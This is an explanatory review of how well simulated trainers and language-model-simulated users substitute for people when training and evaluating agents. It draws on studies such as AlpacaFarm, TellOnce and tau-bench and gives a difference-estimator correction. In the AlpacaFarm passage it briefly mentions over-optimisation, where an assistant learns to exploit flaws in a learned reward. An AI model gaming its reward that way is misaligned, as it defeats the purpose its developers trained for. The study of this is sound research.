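
*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also found that the choice of labels affected some methods more than others. Two of the three methods it compared performed about as well with an oracle's labels as with human ones, while the third did much worse with the oracle's. Applying the same correction to every result with an oracle, such as subtracting 10%, therefore wouldn't fix the comparison between methods.

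The *Uni-RLHF* results allow a broader check. Yuan and colleagues tested six combinations, pairing two kinds of reward model (a plain neural network and a transformer) with three algorithms that learn a policy from recorded behaviour. Ranking the combinations by average score with each kind of label gives the following agreement.

| Group of tasks | Ranking agreement (ρ) | What changed with human labels |
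|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping (9 tasks) | 0.37 | The best combination fell to fifth |
| Mazes (6 tasks) | 0.89 | Two pairs of neighbours swapped places |
| Controlling a robot hand (9 tasks) | 0.94 | One pair of neighbours swapped places |

The combination that fell to fifth used a plain network as the reward model and an algorithm called TD3BC. Its average score dropped from 75 with the oracle's labels to 52 with the workers'. With a transformer as the reward model, TD3BC scored 63 with the oracle's labels and 72 with the workers'. A researcher who had tested only with an oracle would have chosen the wrong reward model for this algorithm. The combination that came first with the workers' labels had been a close second with the oracle's, and its score hardly changed.

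Agreement was high in the other two groups because the three policy-learning algorithms performed so differently on these tasks that changing the labels rarely affected their order. In the robot-hand tasks, for example, TD3BC scored below 6 with every kind of label and reward model, while the other two algorithms scored 40 or more. Simulated trainers are more reliable for ranking algorithms that differ widely than for choosing between close competitors.

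The same seems to be true outside control tasks. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users reproduced people's broad preferences between language models, but they predicted an individual's ranking less accurately than that person's own repeated judgements did.

### Which evidence is enough?

The evidence a researcher needs depends on the decision that rests on it.

| Purpose | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|
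| Finding errors in the code, or checking that an algorithm can recover a known reward | Runs with an oracle |
| Isolating how one limit, such as delay, affects an algorithm | Runs with a noisy oracle that changes only that limit |
| Discarding algorithms that are clearly worse | The same order with several different simulated trainers |
| Choosing between close competitors | A trial with people, or a simulated trainer that has matched people's ranking on similar tasks and algorithms |
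| Estimating how much human time training will take | A trial with people |
| Finding out when people react | Recordings of people |
| Finding out whether an agent does what people want | People's judgement of the finished agent |

Using several simulated trainers helps only if they differ in ways that matter. B-Pref's imperfect teachers all start from the same true reward, so they can all miss an ant that has flipped over. The three models in the *Q-OIL* study differed in when they took over, which was enough to change the ranking of the algorithms. When the ranking changes like this, a trial with people is worth their time.

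Such a trial has to be large enough to detect the difference. In the example with success rates of 70% and 60%, raising the number of runs from 8 to 32 per algorithm would halve the standard error to 5 points, and the worse algorithm would come out ahead only about 2% of the time. The trial of Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping with people did not reproduce the gain seen in simulation, possibly because it was too small.

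Teegavarapu and colleagues had each person train with every algorithm, which makes a trial more efficient because differences between people largely cancel out. The researcher has to vary the order in which people use the algorithms so that practice and boredom don't favour one of them.

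## Can a language model stand in for the users of a language-model agent?

Simulated trainers for robots and game characters press a button, choose a clip or take over the controls. A simulated user of a coding agent or chat assistant has to write messages that correct it, complain, answer its questions or change the subject, as real users do. Researchers usually use another language model to simulate these users.

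### Simulated annotators

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to replace human annotators with language models. It used commercial models such as GPT-4, instead of paid annotators, to choose the better of two assistant replies to the same instruction. A thousand judgements cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (66%).

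However, GPT-4's choices varied less than those of human annotators. Without that variation, the simulation gave different results about over-optimisation, in which an assistant learns to exploit flaws in a learned reward. Dubois and colleagues therefore built 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and reversed 25% of their choices at random. Doing the same to GPT-4's choices would lower its agreement with people from 65% to 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25, or about 58%. Adding noise can therefore make a simulator more useful for studying how agents learn, even when it reduces the simulator's accuracy on individual judgements.

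Random reversals shrink the differences between methods but preserve the methods' ranking. If an annotator prefers a method's replies with probability p, the noisy version of that annotator prefers them with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, so a 10-point lead becomes a 5-point lead.

Methods trained and judged in simulation ranked in almost the same order as they did with human feedback (ρ = 0.98). The comparison included some models that the researchers had not trained, for which only the judges differed. Without those models, ρ was 0.94.

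These annotators saw one instruction and two finished replies. A user in a conversation also decides when to speak, how much to reveal and when to leave, so a simulated user can differ from a real one in more ways.

### How one correction becomes a lasting rule

A coding agent may follow a correction and then repeat the mistake in the next task. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, describe an add-on that turns corrections into written rules without changing the agent's underlying model. It works in four steps:

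1. A language model reads the user's latest message and flags any possible correction.
2. If it finds one, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user is objecting to, and supports its interpretation with the user's exact words.
3. It decides whether the request should last and where it applies, then compares it with the stored rules. It may add a rule, revise one or leave them all unchanged.
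4. Where possible, it writes a check for the rule and tests it on three to nine invented examples. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers, and the check goes into use only if everything matches.

If a user asks the agent to add no dependencies "for this refactor only", TellOnce treats the request as temporary and stores nothing. If the user says "in this project, do not add new dependencies", it stores a rule for that project. In later tasks, it shows the agent the rules that apply and runs their checks before an action, after the agent produces a file, or before it replies. If a check fails, TellOnce can block the action or ask the agent to revise its work.

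The checks matter because agents often break rules they have been given. In a test built from one user's past corrections, six models followed an average of 32% of the user's preferences without any rules, 55% when given all the rules, and 70% when the rules came with explicit criteria and a checker.

The main experiments used simulated users with three different sets of preferences. On one benchmark, ClawArena, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna broke at least one preference in 99.8% of rounds without memory, 73.6% with the best competing memory system and 34.7% with TellOnce. The agent's task scores barely changed.

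Those figures may be better than real users would see. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the simulated users' corrections, turned them into rules and judged whether the agent had followed them. The experiment also removed remarks about the current task before passing the feedback to memory, whereas real users mix such remarks into their feedback. The competing systems had the same advantages, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute rates.

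### Speaking at the right time about the wrong thing

Zhou, Guo and colleagues also tested their method of simulating users on recorded conversations between five AI researchers and their agents. They chose 357 moments when a researcher had corrected the agent and 433 similar moments when the researcher had not. They compared the simulated user's response with the researcher's.

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
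|---|---|---|
| Precision | Simulated corrections that came where the person had also made one | 0.864 |
| Recall | Real corrections where the simulated user also spoke up | 0.953 |
| Specificity | Moments without a real correction where the simulated user also stayed silent | 0.940 |
| Rule recall | Real corrections where the simulated user expressed the same underlying preference | 0.668 |

Of the four tests of validity, the simulated user did well on timing and less well on content. It corrected the agent at about 95 of every 100 points where real users had, but identified the right preference at only 67. At the other 28 points where it made a correction, the agent would have learned that something was wrong but drawn the wrong lesson.

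The precision would also be lower in conversations where corrections are rarer. The test contained almost as many corrections as silences, but Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, found criticism in only about 14% of user turns in ordinary chats with ChatGPT. In 1,000 such turns, the simulated user would catch about 133 of 140 criticisms but also raise about 52 false ones among the other 860 turns. Its precision would be 133 ÷ 185, or 72%. An agent that stored a lasting rule after each false correction would gradually accumulate preferences its users don't have.

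### Prompting a user or training one

The simplest way to build a simulated user is to prompt an existing language model with a goal, background facts and instructions to behave like a person. But most of these models have been trained to be helpful assistants, so they behave unlike typical users. The alternative is to train a model on real conversations to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's.

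Naous and colleagues added a step in which the simulated user privately assesses the assistant's last reply before writing each message. It writes down a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instruction, and whether the user will criticise, praise or simply continue. To create the training data, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred these assessments from real conversations, using what each user wrote next as evidence.

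Only 1.3% of user turns contained praise, and criticism was about 11 times as common. A simulator modelled on people who were deliberately training an agent, such as those who taught the kitchen robot Sophie, would therefore give far too much praise.

Naous and colleagues compared prompted and trained simulators on 4,000 held-out conversations, in which real users had criticised the assistant in 3,464 of 9,484 turns. The table gives each simulator's F1 score for criticising the assistant in the same turns. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R), and a perfect score is 100.

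| Model | Prompted | Trained to write messages | Trained to assess, then write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 57.3 | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 67.1 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 72.4 | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 50.0 | 78.0 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.0 | | |

Training helped the smaller Gemma models most. At 27 billion parameters, the prompted Gemma did slightly better than the one trained to assess replies first. This contradicts the paper's general claim that its trained simulators capture users' criticism better than prompted ones.

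Gemini and every Gemma simulator each missed at least a third of the real users' criticism. The prompted Qwen model criticised too often. It criticised about 70% of turns, and only 38% of its criticisms were on turns that a real user had criticised, compared with 37% for criticising at random.

Gemini's top score warrants some caution because Gemini also supplied the reference labels and judged the simulators' messages. A fairer test used 909 conversations that real users had rated. Ratings from Gemma simulators trained to assess replies correlated with the users' ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for the prompted versions. The improvement was statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest.

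The choice of simulator made little difference to what an assistant learned. Naous and colleagues trained a small assistant with several simulated users, then checked its answers against lists of requirements. It met 29% of the requirements before training and between 40% and 41% afterwards with every simulator. Training with the more realistic simulator gave slightly better results, and using that simulator's private ratings as the reward cut the computation by more than half. But Gemini checked the answers, so the experiment doesn't show which assistant people would prefer.

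### Learning to ask before people lose patience

An agent can also learn which questions to ask. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about missing details before requesting an image from an image generator. They started with full descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. They gave a simulated user the full description and instructed it to answer only what the assistant asked.

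The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details it included in its final description. If the request left out four details and the description contained three of them, the reward was 0.75. The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforced those that recovered more details than the group's average. A full run could involve almost 77,000 simulated conversations, far too many to hold with people.

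One simulated user answered every question. Another could run out of patience, according to this formula:

P(stops within b answers) = (b ÷ B)^1.5

B is the maximum number of questions. If B is 10, the user has a 35% chance of stopping within five answers.

With the patient user, training raised the share of hidden details the assistant recovered from 28% to 78%. When the assistant could not ask questions, training made almost no difference, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. When the test user could stop early, the assistant trained with the impatient user did no better than the one trained with the patient user, recovering 66% of the details compared with 69%.

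The researchers then had 76 people test the assistant that had been trained with the patient user. In each of the 456 rounds, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. A program measured how much closer the questions brought the final image to the photograph, and the gain was almost twice as large with the trained assistant as with the untrained one. The skill therefore transferred from simulated users to people, although the study didn't measure how satisfied people were with the images.

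The simulation was much less accurate about patience. Participants answered 2.8 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. The formula can't produce this difference, because it doesn't depend on what the assistant asks. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop answering once they feel they have communicated enough. The trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer, which may have discouraged some people from answering.

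The formula also appears to make simulated users too patient overall. With a limit of 15 questions, they would answer 9.5 on average and have a 9% chance of stopping within three answers, whereas people stopped that early in at least half of the rounds. The researchers chose the formula by judgement and did not use it to predict the human results.

The training still transferred, probably because asking for a missing detail helps both patient and impatient people. An assistant that had learned to ask its best questions last would have done worse. A better simulator could make the user's chance of stopping depend on how much they still have to tell the assistant.

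### Users who talk too much

*Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that watch someone carry out a task and offer guidance. In one of its simulations, a language model that can process images plays a user cooking in a virtual kitchen. The model follows a profile of the user's skill, speed, trust in AI and tolerance for interruptions. At set points, the software also makes it commit errors such as skipping a step.

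Forty-five people played the same cooking game with the help of various assistants. They behaved very differently from the simulated users:

| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per 100 time steps | 0.39 | 11.70 |
| Assistant messages that received a reply within ten steps | 2% | 79% |
| Average words per message | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Messages that described the user's next action | 1.3% | 23.8% |

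The simulated users spoke 30 times as often as people. The published rate of 16.10 messages per 100 steps makes the gap look even larger, but it leaves out the periods when the software controlled the simulated user's actions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the program talks so much because it has to reconsider very often whether to speak. People also had to type messages on the keyboard they were using to cook, so speaking interrupted their work.

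The study's similarity scores partly hide this problem. The score for ignoring interruptions is 0.82 out of 1, but it compares only how much behaviour changes between users who want frequent guidance and those who want little. People ignored the assistant much more (0.44 and 0.55 on the underlying index for the two groups) than simulated users did (0.13 and 0.28).

An assistant doesn't always score better with a more talkative user, although a user who announces each action should make its job easier by giving it a chance to prevent mistakes. Zheng and colleagues tested one assistant on the same 90 episodes with four different models playing the user. The assistant completed between 21% and 29% of tasks in time with three of them, but only 2% with Qwen3.8-27B, the most talkative. That model may have been too weak to follow the complicated instructions for playing a user.

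### Do these errors flatter the agent?

The most direct test replaced simulated users with people while keeping the agent and tasks the same. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests to an airline and an online shop. They compared these people with 31 language models in the same role.

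The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers tended to supply all the necessary information at once and to redirect the conversation politely when the agent made a mistake, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues call an "easy mode" for the agent. 49% of GPT-4o's turns were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's turns.

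The study shows that changing the user changed the score, but it doesn't show which of the user's habits was responsible. Being polite may matter much less than giving complete information. The researchers also grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates with simulated users to those with people. For GPT-4o, the average gap was 9.6 percentage points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. A simulated user can therefore sound quite unlike a customer and still give a realistic success rate.

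Four models trained specifically to imitate people or users instead lowered the agent's success rate below its rate with human users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-playing instructions, not to greater realism. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulated user is suitably demanding.

The direction of the error can change even within one benchmark. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's shopping tasks. Simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too poor on hard ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the language model that played the user shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage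 points, enough to reverse a close comparison between two agents tested with different simulated users.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) checks whether simulated users follow their instructions, and counts leaking information, inventing facts or stopping early as failures. The most common failure barely affected the agent's reward, so a researcher who looks only at success rates could miss it. An agent trained on conversations with these failures could learn to rely on users who say things they shouldn't know.

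The automatic score may also differ from what users think. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and judged 33% of those marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Customers can't see the shop's database, so some of them may have missed a real error, but the benchmark also marks some acceptable solutions as failures. Simulated users' ratings don't resolve this disagreement, because they tend to be more favourable than people's.

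Telling a simulated user to act more like a person does not reliably make it a better substitute for one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

### Correcting a large simulated sample with a small human one

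Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then asking people to complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Researchers should report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as they did in simulation.

The human results can also correct the simulated ones. A standard method from survey statistics, the difference estimator, uses tasks that both kinds of user have completed:

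corrected rate = simulated rate on the large sample + (human rate − simulated rate on the shared tasks)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 78% of 1,000 tasks with simulated users. On another 100 tasks, it succeeds 77% of the time with simulated users and 63% with people. The corrected rate is 78 + (63 − 77), or 64%.

How much this saves depends on how often simulated and human users lead to the same outcome on the same task. The 100 human results alone give a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. If the outcomes differ on 20 of the shared tasks, with 17 succeeding only in simulation and three only with people, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the 1,000 simulated tasks add very little. If the outcomes differ on only six, five in one direction and one in the other, the standard error falls to about 2.7 points, which would take about 300 tasks to reach with people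 alone.

Each agent needs its own correction. If simulated users add 14 points to one agent's success rate and 5 to another's, subtracting the same amount from both would still favor the first by 9 points. People should also test both agents on the same tasks, so that differences in task difficulty largely cancel out.

The correction also applies only to the mix of tasks and people in the human sample. If simulated users overstate success by 10 points on moderate tasks and understate it by 10 points on hard ones, the average correction for a sample with equal numbers of each is zero, even though the results for both are wrong. Researchers can avoid this by calculating a separate correction for each level of difficulty and each group of users, if each group is large enough.

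Finally, the correction should rely on human conversations that were not used to adjust the simulated user, because it will look more accurate on the conversations it was adjusted to match. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore advise improving the simulator with one set of conversations and testing it on another, with different people and tasks.
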